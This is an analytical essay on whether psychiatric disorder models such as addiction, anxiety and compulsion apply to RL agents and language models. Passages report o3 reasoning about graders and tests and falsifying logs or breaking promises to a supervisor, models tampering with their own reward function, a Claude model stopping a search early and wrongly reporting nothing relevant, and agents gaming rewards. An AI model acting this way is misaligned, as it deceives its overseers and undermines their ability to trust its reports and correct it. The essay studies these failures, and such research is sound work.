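The drug tile therefore becomes the better choice at a bonus of between about 0.01 and 0.016, or slightly more if running out of time carries a penalty. The author reports a "vulnerability threshold" near 0.05, where the drug is already worth at least three times as much as the goal. Agents that stayed on the tile at that bonus were maximising their reward, while those that ignored it at 0.02 were probably making a mistake, perhaps because they had found the goal first and kept returning to it.

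The depressed agents earned less reward than they could have. In the lava grid, the goal is about eight forward moves from the start. The added effort penalty of 0.02 per move totals 0.16 for the trip, and reaching the goal earns nearly 1, yet the agents almost stopped moving. An untrained agent wanders, is penalized for every move and rarely finds the goal, so it may learn to stand still before it learns that the reward for reaching the goal outweighs the penalties.

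The anxious agents also overreacted to the penalty. The richer goal gave a reward of 1 and the safer one 0.15. At the second-weakest penalty, 0.03 per step, even 15 steps in sight of the lava would subtract at most 0.45, so the richer goal was still the better choice. The agents took it only 20% of the time. Some of this shortfall may be ordinary training failure, since even the agents without the penalty took it only 73% of the time.

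The author repeated three of the changes in a three-dimensional environment, where agents saw images instead of a coded grid. The effort penalty again stopped agents from moving, and the drug bonus kept them near the drug. The third change, meant to induce anxiety, could not increase avoidance because ordinary agents already avoided the threat completely.

### Removal and exposure

The author then continued training the most severely affected agents, either keeping the added term or removing it. There were five runs for each disorder. Agents with anxiety and PTSD also received a treatment modelled on exposure therapy, in which a patient faces a feared situation and learns that it is safe.

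| Disorder | Measure | Term kept | Term removed | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Deaths | 53% | 0% | |
| OCD | Checking | 23% | 0% | |
| Addiction | Time on the drug tile | 68% | 0% | |
| Depression | Forward moves | 0% | 20% | |
| Impulsivity | Choice of the larger, later reward | 11% | 0% | |
| Anxiety | Choice of the richer goal | 0% | 20% | 93% |
| PTSD | Use of the short route | 0% | 20% | 90% |

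Addiction, checking and mania stopped once the added term was removed, but anxiety and PTSD mostly persisted. The recovery rate for each of these two was 20%, with an error margin of 39 percentage points, which is what one complete recovery in five runs would give. The same calculation suggests that exposure cured 14 of 15 anxious agents and 9 of 10 with PTSD.

The difference depends on what the agents experience after the change. An agent that goes to the drug tile finds out that the tile no longer pays, so its value falls. An agent that avoids a corridor never finds out that the corridor no longer carries a penalty. Suppose training has left it with a value of −2 for the corridor, which is now really worth 1, and a value of 0.15 for the safe route. With a learning rate of 0.1, the corridor's value after n trips is

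1 − 3 × 0.9ⁿ

This exceeds 0.15 after 12 trips. If the agent enters the corridor once every 1,000 games, those trips would take about 12,000 games.

The first treatment added a reward for reaching the feared route, but it failed because the agents never went there to collect it. The treatment that worked penalised the safe route and gradually reduced that penalty to zero. In the example, a large enough penalty would immediately make the corridor the better choice, so the agent could make its 12 trips in 12 games. By the time the penalty had gone, the agent would prefer the corridor without it.

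Exposure works here only because the corridor is now safe. If entering it still brought a large penalty, the agent would learn that it had been right to stay away.

The paper distinguishes disorders that depend on a continuing distortion of reward from those that have become habits. It may be better to divide them by whether the behaviour itself produces evidence against the belief that sustains it. This would also explain why depression improved only partly and impulsivity didn't improve at all. The depressed agent stands still, so it rarely discovers that moving is no longer penalised, while the impulsive agent always takes the near reward and so never reaches the larger one.

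The quick recovery from addiction is less encouraging for people, because doctors can't switch off a drug's effect as the experiment did. The simulated checkers also didn't need exposure combined with preventing the compulsion, a standard treatment for OCD, because they had been checking only for the bonus. The experiment suggests that correcting a reward may not correct the behaviour it has already produced. If an agent has learned to avoid something, developers may also have to make it try again.

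### Claims of emergence

According to the paper, three findings emerged without being written into the reward. The difference in recovery is the strongest. No term in the reward makes avoidance hard to treat, although we would expect this result from any agent that learns only from what it tries.

The second claim is that mania mirrors anxiety on a plot of how strongly agents approach reward and avoid threats. The plot instead puts them at roughly a right angle from the centre, with anxiety at (0, 1) and mania at (1, −0.2). Some opposition would be unsurprising anyway, because one disorder penalises threats in view and the other penalises threats out of view. A separate analysis without hand-chosen axes distinguished the disorders, but only moderately well.

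The third claim is that some pairs of disorders have a combined effect that isn't the sum of their separate effects. With anxiety and depression, a high enough penalty for effort made agents stop moving, so they couldn't choose the risky goal whether they were anxious or not. With mania and impulsivity, agents given only the strongest mania penalty died in 82% of games, but adding even the weaker of two levels of impulsivity reduced this to zero. The author argues that walking into lava takes several committed steps, which a short-sighted agent won't take, and therefore predicts that impulsivity makes manic risk-taking less deadly in people.

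The manic agents may instead have died to escape their penalty. At the strongest setting, they lose up to 0.3 for each step with the lava out of view, so a ten-step walk to the goal could bring a penalty of 3 for a reward of only 1. Under the standard MiniGrid rules, lava ends the game with a reward of 0, and an agent two steps away would lose at most 0.6 by walking into it. Over a long game, a penalty of 0.3 per step adds up to 30 at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 1.5 at 0.8, the level of impulsivity at which the deaths stopped. A short-sighted agent therefore has much less to gain by dying. If this is why the deaths stopped, the experiment gives little support to the prediction about people, because the agents were not taking risks in pursuit of reward.

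## Where the analogy with human disorders fails

Researchers can make an agent behave as if it had a disorder by changing its reward or its learning rule. It is a further claim that people and AI agents come to have the same disorders when nobody builds them in. That claim rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Animals and AI agents learn from reward by similar rules.
2. Addiction, compulsion and anhedonia are faults in those rules.
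3. AI agents can therefore develop the same faults.
4. A remedy that works on such a fault in people should have a counterpart that works in AI agents.

Similar learning rules are not enough to show that an AI agent can have a human disorder, because an agent can have a fault only if it has the part that fails. In Redish's model of cocaine addiction, the drug keeps the prediction error above zero. An AI agent may calculate the same error, but nothing in ordinary training keeps it above zero. A remedy must also act on whatever sustains the fault, which may differ between a person and an agent even when the fault is the same.

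### Reward as a training signal and as a goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that an agent trained on reward need not want reward. In policy-gradient training, the algorithm uses the reward to decide how to change the weights, and the model may never receive the number. Suppose a cleaning robot sees only camera images. If it happens to steer toward dark specks and picks up some dust, training strengthens that steering. The robot doesn't have to represent reward at all, let alone prefer it to a clean floor. *Demand characteristics* draws on Turner's argument to separate knowing about a training signal from being driven by it. It compares the signal to dopamine, which reinforces what people do whether or not they understand the chemistry.

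Engineers could test the robot by giving it a choice between a clean floor with no reward and a button that raises its reward but leaves the floor dirty. A robot that had learned to steer toward specks would ignore the button.

This objection only slightly weakens the models of addiction. Smokers want cigarettes rather than bursts of dopamine, and in Redish's equation dopamine only raises the stored value of taking the drug. A pathology can therefore come from a signal that the agent neither represents nor pursues. But Turner's argument does undermine the inference that an agent will do anything for reward because reward shaped it, an inference that many predictions of wireheading rely on.

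Theories of human behaviour have a similar problem. De Font Reaulx points out that reward in people has to be simple enough to match an innate signal that drives learning, but should also be something people ultimately try to achieve. It isn't obvious that anything in a person fits both descriptions.

Language models are a harder case than the robot because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore appear early in reinforcement learning and be strengthened if they lead to high scores. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its o3 model's written reasoning increasingly discussed how something outside the task might grade or monitor it. This change occurred during a stage of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the reasoning included a remark that the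 task looked like such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tests. In at least one test, reasoning about oversight became more common while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

As the model reasoned more about oversight, its rate of misconduct rose or stayed about as high in many of the alignment tests, although successful reward hacking during this stage of training remained very rare. Later training had mixed effects. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, this reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model in the first test had stopped thinking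 about oversight or had only stopped writing about it.

A model's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of what controls its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model had learned about its grader by training copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what the grader rewards. They then measured whether the copies' behaviour changed to match. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so the copies had no examples of the behaviour to imitate.

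Early versions of the experiment failed because the models generalised from one authority to another. A model that learned that graders like double quotation marks might also use them to please users. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the grader and a second party opposite preferences in each set of documents, and swapped those preferences for another copy of the model.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The table shows how often two versions of o3, from early and late in the same stage of training, broke the promise.

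| Version | Grader rewards finishing, OpenAI's leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Choices of coding style showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the influence of the grader's preference grew during training whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. The balance between those other parties changed much less. Training that taught models to hack their reward also increased the average shift toward the grader's preferred style on one set of tasks, from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

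The experiment closely resembles a devaluation test. The researchers changed what the model had learned about the value of an outcome, without rewarding it for either choice, and its behaviour changed accordingly. The late version of o3 was therefore acting less out of habit and more by planning how to get the grader's approval. If a model breaks promises because it correctly predicts that doing so will earn reward, the fault is in the task, and the behaviour should not be called a compulsion.

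The evidence for a growing trend comes from one training run, before safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it treats approval as an end or as a way to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other aims that are easy to confuse with these, such as getting each action reinforced or being deployed regardless of reward. These aims would often produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later.

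Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a milder effect. Anthropic used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into sentences, and checked the results with simpler measurements. In a different version of the model, signs that it was aware of a grader increased during training, mainly in environments with an AI grader that the model could exploit. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness, the model flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, said less often that it was following instructions, and earned less reward, but its solutions stayed mostly the same. Anthropic found little awareness of graders in transcripts of the model's use inside the company.

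Turner was right that reward does not automatically become a goal, but we can't tell from that argument what a particular model has learned. The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it expects a grader to reward. They don't show wireheading, which would require a model to choose the reward signal itself over everything else.

### Learning without changing the weights

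In Redish's model, the value of a drug grows with every dose. The weights of most deployed language models don't change during use, so these models may have nothing that can grow in this way.

A network can learn with fixed weights, however, if it stores what it has learned in its activity. Suppose one part of the activity holds an estimate v, and at each step the fixed weights combine it with the latest reward r:

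new v = 0.7v + 0.3r

This is the same as v + 0.3(r − v), the usual learning rule with a learning rate of 0.3 and no later states to consider. If v starts at 0 and three rewards of 1 follow, v rises to 0.3, 0.51 and then 0.66, while the weights 0.7 and 0.3 stay the same.

Networks can acquire learning rules through training. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted the weights of recurrent networks, which carry activity forward from one step to the next. The activity of the trained network then carried out a second reinforcement learning algorithm, which could differ greatly from the first, including in its learning rate. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) called the second algorithm "fast" and the first "slow". Their network received its own past actions and rewards as input and kept its activity over several attempts at the same problem.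 On new small problems, it did nearly as well as algorithms people had designed for them.

Something similar can happen in a language model trained only to predict text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement learning tasks in its prompt. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate Llama's internal activity into many distinct features, some of which closely matched temporal-difference errors. Altering these features confirmed that Llama was using them to calculate errors and the values of actions.

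This answers much of the objection, because a fault in learning could now exist inside a conversation. Suppose a model's fixed weights implement a learning rate of 0.2 for wins and 0.1 for losses. Over one long game, its estimate of the value of a 50% chance of winning 1 would settle at about 0.67, as it would for a gambler with those rates. A new conversation would remove the inflated value but not the tendency to form it, so the fault would be lasting in the sense that a reward pathology requires, even if no memory of the bets carried over. If a program saved notes from one conversation and added them to the next, the inflated value could carry over too.

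Inner learning also weakens one advantage of studying machines. Engineers can look up the learning rate of the training algorithm, but they can't infer from it how fast the model learns from its context. They would have to estimate that speed from the model's choices, as psychologists do with people, or find it in the network's activity.

A model can calculate a reward prediction error in context only if the text contains something it can treat as reward, such as a slot machine's payout. It can't do this with a training score that never appears in the text. Llama's tasks were also simple, so the result doesn't show that similar signals govern a long programming project or the betting in the slot-machine study.

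Demircan's features allow a stricter test of addiction. Researchers could hold the error feature above zero whenever a model chose one option, regardless of the reward. This would reproduce the floor in Redish's equation, which the drugs in the Snake and grid experiments lacked. If the model's preference for the option kept growing over a long session, it would have the fault that Redish attributed to cocaine users. If the preference levelled off, the model's learning would have compensated in some way that his equation leaves out.

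### No body to regulate

Long-term drug use can cause tolerance, where the same dose has less effect, and withdrawal, where stopping makes the person ill. Most AI agents have no bodily state that could change like this. Models of addiction that depend on such changes therefore do not apply to these agents, but this objection does not affect other models.

| Explanation of addiction | What it requires | In AI agents |
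|---|---|---|
| The user tops up the drug when its level falls | A body that clears the drug | Absent |
| The body defends a set point that has moved | An internal level to keep in balance | Absent unless designers add one |
| Bodily state or a sensitised dopamine system amplifies "wanting" | A state that rescales learned values | Usually absent |
| The prediction error never reaches zero | Something that acts directly on the error | Possible if someone interferes with it |
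| Past use makes the next dose worth more | An environment that keeps a record of past use | Possible |
| Wins change expectations more than losses | Unequal learning rates | Possible |
| Habit prevails over planning | Two ways of choosing that can disagree | Possible |
| Later harm counts for too little | A low discount factor | Common |

The set-point models are incomplete for people and animals as well, since they don't explain gambling or why craving grows during abstinence. Manu adds that rats with experience of heroin or methamphetamine consistently choose the company of another rat over the drug. In one study, this preference held across drugs and doses, and in rats with more severe addiction. How much an animal seeks a drug depends on its bodily state, but also strongly on the alternatives available.

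Designers could build a set point into a machine. If a robot earned reward for bringing its battery closer to 60% charge, a fault that raised the target to 95% would make it spend much longer at the charger. The robot would still be pursuing its target accurately, like the animal in Keramati's model whose set point has moved. But this fault could occur only because the designers had added a set point, so the example doesn't show that ordinary AI agents are at risk.

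Language models do have one resource that runs down, the number of tokens they can still process. Anthropic's card describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 had to search a collection of papers exhaustively. It stopped after one search and reported that there was nothing relevant, with 2.43 million tokens left. The readout of its internal activity suggested that it had treated its budget as nearly exhausted. This resembles feeling hungry without needing food, but the model had no target level of tokens to maintain, so the error was a mistaken estimate rather than a disturbed set point.

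The absence of a body matters more for the reasons people use drugs. Manu draws on the philosopher Hanna Pickard, who argues that people often take drugs to relieve distress, to belong to a group or to give their days a routine. An AI agent has no chronic pain or loneliness to relieve. Even when its choices resemble those of an addict, it lacks these reasons for starting and continuing, and it can't be treated by giving it company.

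### Symptoms learned from text

A language model is trained on many accounts of anxiety, shame and addiction, so it can describe a symptom without having anything like its cause. Clinicians normally begin by asking a patient what is wrong, but this method is unreliable with a language model.

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. They asked the models ordinary therapy questions about their past and relationships, then gave them psychiatric questionnaires. All three models described their early training as a chaotic childhood, reinforcement learning as punishment and safety testing as betrayal, though no prompt had suggested these descriptions. Claude declined the role and said it had no feelings to report.

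The scores depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. The GAD-7 questionnaire measures anxiety from 0 to 21, and scores of 15 or more count as severe in people.

| Model | One question at a time | Whole questionnaire at once |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |

ChatGPT and Grok often recognised the complete questionnaire and gave answers near the healthy end of the scale. Gemini recognised it too but often kept reporting symptoms. In a later experiment, included in the July 2026 version of the paper, the therapist's manner had an even clearer effect. Scores were in the moderate or severe range in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist, 96% with one who used the style of cognitive therapy, and none with a neutral therapist or one who kept firm boundaries. A person's anxiety may also vary with the listener,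 but a severe disorder would probably not disappear every time the therapist became less friendly.

The models' stories were more stable than their scores. If the models had been building up a character during the conversation, clearing the history before each question should have weakened the theme of training as injury. Over 200 sessions, clearing it made little difference on average (0.13 standard deviations), and the theme was equally common in first answers with and without a shared history. When Khadangi and colleagues banned technical words such as "training", the models expressed related ideas in other words. The theme also appeared when they presented the conversation as a performance review.

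Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable way of describing themselves, organised around the conflict between being useful and being constrained. They make no claim about consciousness or suffering. Their results count against the simple explanation that a therapy prompt creates the whole performance. But a stable self-description could still be a script. Any model with information about how developers train chatbots has the material for one, and a question about its past or shortcomings can prompt it to use that material.

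The questionnaires are even further from the mechanisms behind compulsion and anhedonia. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 65 out of 72 on a measure of obsessive-compulsive symptoms, but the score came from its responses to statements about checking and washing, and nobody measured whether it rechecked its work more than other models did. A better test would give the same model gambles, or a task with a harmless threat, under the conditions that produce high and low anxiety scores. If its score rose from 0 to 15 but its choices stayed the same, the anxiety would exist only in its answers. If it also began to avoid safe options, whatever raised the score would be affecting its behaviour too.

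That second possibility is the best reply to the objection, since an imitated pattern can control what a model does. Anthropic found a possible example in a long session of Claude Mythos 5 optimising code. The model never mentioned being tired, but when it decided to wind down the work, the readout of its internal activity included phrases such as "I'm tired, risk of errors increases". The model has no muscles that need rest, so it may have learned from people that long work leads to mistakes and that one should then stop. Anthropic warns that the readout tool can invent details, and did not report testing whether this "fatigue" caused the model to stop. If it did, the behaviour would come from human text, and it would count as a reward pathology only if reward had strengthened it.

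The objection about imitation also applies only to agents that learned from human writing. The boat-racing agent that circled for bonuses and the agents that avoided a safe corridor had no such training, so their failures came from reward and experience. When a language model and a simple agent fail in the same way under the same conditions, imitation becomes a less likely explanation for the language model's failure.

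### Disagreement about the human disorders

Even a perfect account of AI agents would leave the comparison uncertain, because researchers have not agreed on what goes wrong in people. Part of the difficulty is measurement. When two measures are noisy, the correlation between them shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first × reliability of second)

Reliability runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for a perfect measure. If learning rate and anhedonia truly correlate at 0.3, but their measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.19. A study would need about 215 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 85 if both measures were perfect. Many of the patient studies had far fewer participants.

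Better measurement would not solve everything, since Pike and colleagues found that people's parameters mostly didn't carry over from one task to another. One reason may be that the best learning rate depends on the task. A good learner should react less and less to each new result when a slot machine's odds are fixed, but should keep reacting strongly when the odds keep changing. A fitted learning rate therefore reflects the task as well as the person.

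Matching an AI agent to a patient group by a single number is risky. If a language model and a group of gamblers both have a low learning rate for losses in one task, they may still differ in the next. A convincing match would need several tasks, the same model fitted to both, and a change in the task that shifts the parameters of both in the same direction.

The theory that dopamine carries the prediction error, on which Redish's model depends, is also disputed. In 2022 Jeong and colleagues proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to the events before it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Looking back can give a different answer from looking forward. If a tone comes before every reward but only half of all tones lead to one, an animal looking forward would learn that the tone predicts reward half the time, while an animal looking back would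 learn that a tone came before every reward.

Jeong and colleagues reported several results in mice that seemed to fit their theory better than the prediction-error theory. In 2025 Qian and colleagues replied with experiments showing that extra rewards given without the cue weakened mice's responses to the cue. A temporal-difference model could explain the mice's dopamine signals if it represented the task suitably, while Jeong and colleagues' theory could not. The prediction-error theory has therefore survived a serious challenge, although its predictions depend heavily on how the modeller divides the task into states.

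Even if dopamine carries the error, it may not explain every effect of a drug. Manu cites evidence that cocaine can activate a signalling pathway in the hippocampus and hypothalamus without one of the main dopamine receptors, although the same pathway in the striatum and prefrontal cortex depends on that receptor.

Habit-based accounts also have problems. Manu describes a review of brain imaging in which the circuits for goal-directed choice remained largely intact in addiction, while stress, low mood and severe drug use increased activity in habit circuits. In other experiments, low mood restored the appeal of a drug that researchers had just devalued. That looks more like a person valuing the drug more when they feel worse than like a habit that ignores the drug's value. Pickard argues that much of what people call compulsion is a preference for short-term relief, which poverty, trauma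 and stress strengthen.

If this is right, the claim that disorders are faults in learning rules is too narrow, because some disorders start in a person's circumstances. The broader division into faults of task, method and experience can include these cases, but it makes the parallel with AI less exciting, since many things can go wrong in an agent's circumstances and only a few of them resemble addiction.

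The disagreement over the dopamine theory affects only the human side of the comparison. A programmer wrote the Q-learner's equation, so nobody has to infer from brain recordings whether it uses a temporal-difference error. If neuroscientists abandoned the dopamine theory, the Q-learner would still overestimate noisy values, and double Q-learning would still correct it. But we would lose the reason for calling its fault the same as a person's. Explanations that don't rely on dopamine, such as steep discounting or a false belief about the consequences, would still apply to people as well as to artificial agents.

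### Suffering and blame

Psychiatric diagnoses usually require distress or difficulty in daily life, so a clinical word suggests that someone is suffering. Agents in the grid experiment stopped moving because each forward step carried a small penalty. Calling them "depressed" suggested a low mood, but the experiment gave no evidence of one. It also gave no evidence that AI systems can't suffer, though someone who learns that the word is only a comparison may conclude this.

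Khadangi and colleagues warn about chatbots that offer mental health support while describing themselves as punished, ashamed and replaceable. A vulnerable user may take such a chatbot for a fellow sufferer and feel obliged to look after it.

Clinical language can also misplace blame. Calling a model "addicted to passing tests" makes the failure sound like a weakness of the model, when its developers may have written a reward that encouraged cheating. Manu argues that the view of addiction as a brain disease has shaped how society stigmatises it, and that stigma among health professionals makes doctors reluctant to screen for addiction or begin treatment. Many people also recover without treatment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of compulsion as a complete loss of control. Many specialists think this picture of addiction is unfair to patients, which is a good reason not to use it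 to explain chatbots.

Psychiatric terms have still been useful. They led researchers to try exposure on agents that avoided a safe route. Exposure worked, whereas removing the penalty alone mostly had not. An engineer might have thought of exposure without psychiatry, but psychiatrists had already described the problem and tested a treatment.

A simple precaution is to replace the clinical word with the mechanism and check what meaning is lost. For example, "the agent is addicted to the tile" becomes "the agent stays on the tile because each step there gives a reward of 0.05, which over a long game adds up to more than the reward for reaching the goal". The second sentence drops the suggestion of craving, which nobody had measured, and an engineer can see from it which number to change.

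## Whether the scheme diagnoses and predicts better than other lists

Classifying AI failures by mechanism is worthwhile only if it leads to better repairs than simpler labels would. It means identifying whether a fault lies in the task, the method or the experience, and what keeps it going. The alternatives are the lists of AI failures that engineers already have and the symptom manuals that other researchers have written for machines.

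### Three failures under three classifications

Engineering lists mostly sort failures by what the agent exploits. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) has six categories, including specification gaming (satisfying the literal reward while defeating its purpose) and reward tampering (interfering with the reward mechanism). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts exploits by where they happen, whether in surface features of an answer, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the surrounding tools and tests. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) has only two classes, which overlap. They are flawed rewards, which designers revise, and loopholes in the environment, which they close.

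*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) sorts by behaviour instead. It describes 32 syndromes, such as "Obsessive-Computational Disorder" for unnecessary reasoning loops and excessive checks. It uses the psychiatric terms as analogies and doesn't claim that machines are ill.

Three failures show how the classifications differ. In the first, the boat circled for bonuses instead of finishing its race. The second involves Auto-GPT, a 2023 program in which a language model set its own tasks. Users reported that it repeated redundant tasks and ran up large bills without producing anything useful. In the third, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on increasingly exploitable tasks, and some then rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports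 that such tampering occurred less than 1% of the time, but that neither retraining on honest behaviour nor training against harmful behaviour eliminated it.

| Failure | Engineering list | Symptom manual | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circles for bonuses | Specification gaming | Perhaps "Inverse Reward Internalization" | Task: circling is worth more than finishing |
| Auto-GPT repeats tasks | No clear category, since it gains no reward | "Obsessive-Computational Disorder" | Unknown without further tests |
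| Model rewrites its reward function | Reward tampering | No close match | Experience: earlier tasks rewarded smaller exploits. Task: the reward is open to editing |

The engineering list is enough for the boat example, because an engineer who reads "specification gaming" knows to change the reward. Identifying the mechanism adds more in the tampering case, where closing the loophole would not undo what the agent had learned from earlier tasks. Only the symptom manual has a label for Auto-GPT's behavior. Watson and Hessami link that label to training that rewards too much thoroughness, but Auto-GPT may have lost track of what it had done.

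The symptom label for the boat is misleading. Watson and Hessami summarise "Inverse Reward Internalization" as systematically pursuing the opposite of one's goals, but the boat pursued its reward accurately. They asked 12 people to diagnose 20 short case descriptions, and this label was one of three choices for the boat. On average, a participant chose the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. If all 12 had guessed at random among three options, the figure would have been about 48%, so the labels are fairly easy to apply consistently. But people can agree on a label that gives the wrong cause, and Watson and Hessami acknowledge that their categories still need extensive testing.

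### Psychiatry's attempt to classify by mechanism

Psychiatry has the same problem with its symptom manual, the DSM. In *New diagnosis in psychiatry*, McGorry, Hickie and colleagues (2025) explain that explicit criteria, introduced from the 1970s, helped clinicians agree on diagnoses more often, at least in research. The diagnoses still did little to identify causes or guide treatment.

One reason is that a symptom such as addiction can have several causes, and the same cause can produce different symptoms. Stephan, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Charting the landscape of priority problems in psychiatry, part 1*, give the example of an imbalance in learning from good and bad outcomes, which may lead one person to gamble compulsively and help another to persevere after setbacks.

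The US National Institute of Mental Health developed the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) to study such mechanisms across diagnoses. Researchers measure functions such as reward learning and habit on a scale from normal to abnormal, using brain activity, behaviour and questionnaires. RDoC has prompted much research, but it is not a diagnostic manual.

It also hasn't removed the need for expert judgement about what belongs on the list. Yücel, Oldenhof and colleagues (2018), in *A transdiagnostic dimensional approach towards a neuropsychological assessment for addiction*, asked 37 addiction specialists to rate RDoC's 39 constructs. At least 80% considered seven constructs of primary importance, including reward valuation, reward learning and habit. One of the seven, compulsivity, was not in RDoC, and the specialists added it themselves. Since compulsive behaviour can come from habit, perseveration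 or doubt, compulsivity looks more like a symptom than a mechanism.

RDoC's record in treatment is weaker than its record in research. *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development* (Magaraggia, Di Cesare and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators have not approved any treatment developed explicitly on its principles. The most promising candidate was aticaprant, a drug that blocks κ-opioid receptors. In an early trial, researchers selected patients with marked anhedonia across several mood and anxiety diagnoses. After eight weeks, the drug had reduced their anhedonia and increased activity in the ventral striatum when they expected a reward. A second trial, in people with depression, was also encouraging, but the developer halted a later-stage trial in March 2025 because the drug did not seem effective enough.

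Magaraggia and colleagues point out that the halted trial went back to selecting patients by diagnosis and judged the drug mainly by a general depression score. These choices could have hidden a benefit for anhedonia. That explanation is less convincing for navacaprant, a similar drug, because its later-stage trial also measured anhedonia and found no significant benefit overall. A treatment can therefore act on the intended mechanism and still not help patients enough.

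Psychiatry now seems to be moving toward combining approaches. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes recording biological measures and symptoms that occur in several disorders alongside diagnoses. AI researchers could similarly use a symptom label to report a failure and a mechanism to choose the repair.

### Diagnosing an agent that re-runs its tests

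Suppose a coding agent fixes a function, runs the test the user asked for and sees it pass. It then runs the same test four more times on the same code before submitting its work. There are at least four possible causes:

- **Reward for checking:** training pays for each check, whatever the result.
- **Stored habit:** an earlier stage of training, or text the model learned from, left a tendency to run tests before submitting.
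- **Unresolved uncertainty:** the agent still doubts that the code works.
- **A prediction error that never cancels:** each check strengthens the tendency to check again, however well the agent has learned what to expect.

Developers can run tests to separate these causes. To test for a reward, they can train two fresh copies of the model, one with the reward for checks and one without. To devalue the outcome, they can tell the agent that the user has abandoned the function, so the test result no longer matters, but leave the rest of the job in place. To supply certainty, they can show the agent that the code hasn't changed and that the test always gives the same result on the same code. The agent's weights stay fixed in the devaluation and certainty tests, so it can't relearn.

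The remaining test tracks how strongly the agent prefers checking as training continues. A language model usually has no stored value to read, but developers can calculate its log-odds of re-running the test rather than submitting. The log-odds can keep rising after the probability is almost 100%, from 4.6 at 99% to 9.2 at 99.99%.

| Cause | Train without a reward for checks | Devalue the result | Supply certainty | Track the preference |
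|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for checking | Re-runs don't develop | Re-runs continue | Re-runs continue | Rises, then levels off |
| Stored habit | Re-runs occur anyway | Re-runs continue | Re-runs continue | Doesn't keep rising |
| Unresolved uncertainty | Re-runs occur anyway | Re-runs stop | Re-runs stop | Doesn't keep rising |
| Error that never cancels | Re-runs occur anyway | Re-runs continue | Re-runs continue | Keeps rising |

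Removing the reward distinguishes a reward for checking from a habit, and devaluing the result distinguishes a habit from uncertainty. Supplying certainty distinguishes uncertainty from both a reward for checking and an error that never cancels. Tracking the preference distinguishes an error that never cancels from both a reward for checking and a habit.

The devaluation and certainty tests need careful wording, because an agent might stop if it takes the new information as an instruction not to test. The prompt should state facts without recommending an action, and a control group should get an equally long message about something irrelevant. An agent might also keep testing because it doubts the assurance that the test is reliable. If it continues after that assurance but stops when the result no longer matters, distrust is a more likely explanation than habit.

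### Matching the remedy to the cause

If training rewards checks, developers should remove that reward, but this may not stop an agent that already re-runs its tests. Suppose four answers all succeed, and two of them include a re-run. A bonus of 0.1 gives scores of 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, so group relative policy optimization gives the answers with re-runs an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Without the bonus, all four scores are 1 and every advantage is zero, so these answers don't train the agent to stop re-running tests. Replacing the bonus with a penalty of 0.01 per re-run would give the answers with re-runs an advantage of −1 and the others +1.

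If the agent reruns the test out of habit, developers can train it at the point where it chooses between submitting and running the test again. If it reruns the test because it is uncertain, they can supply better evidence or a rule for when to stop. If the error never cancels, they have to repair the learning algorithm so that the error can fall to zero and below. This last fault is unlikely under group relative policy optimization, where the advantages can't all stay positive, so only a programming mistake or a deliberate change would probably produce it.

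### What causes extra checks in current agents

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,200 runs from four combinations of model and agent software. Agents repeated identical tests without changing the code in 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the combination. The main reasons were that they knew too little about how to test a particular project, were trying to recover an unclear result, or had stopped making progress. In one case, Claude Code ran a test eight times in the same way and kept getting the same error.

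These causes suggest uncertainty, but many of the re-runs followed a failed or unclear test rather than a pass. Guidance written by the researchers reduced the total cost of tasks by 8% to 42%, but it also targeted two other kinds of waste, so the saving doesn't show how much of the re-running came from missing knowledge.

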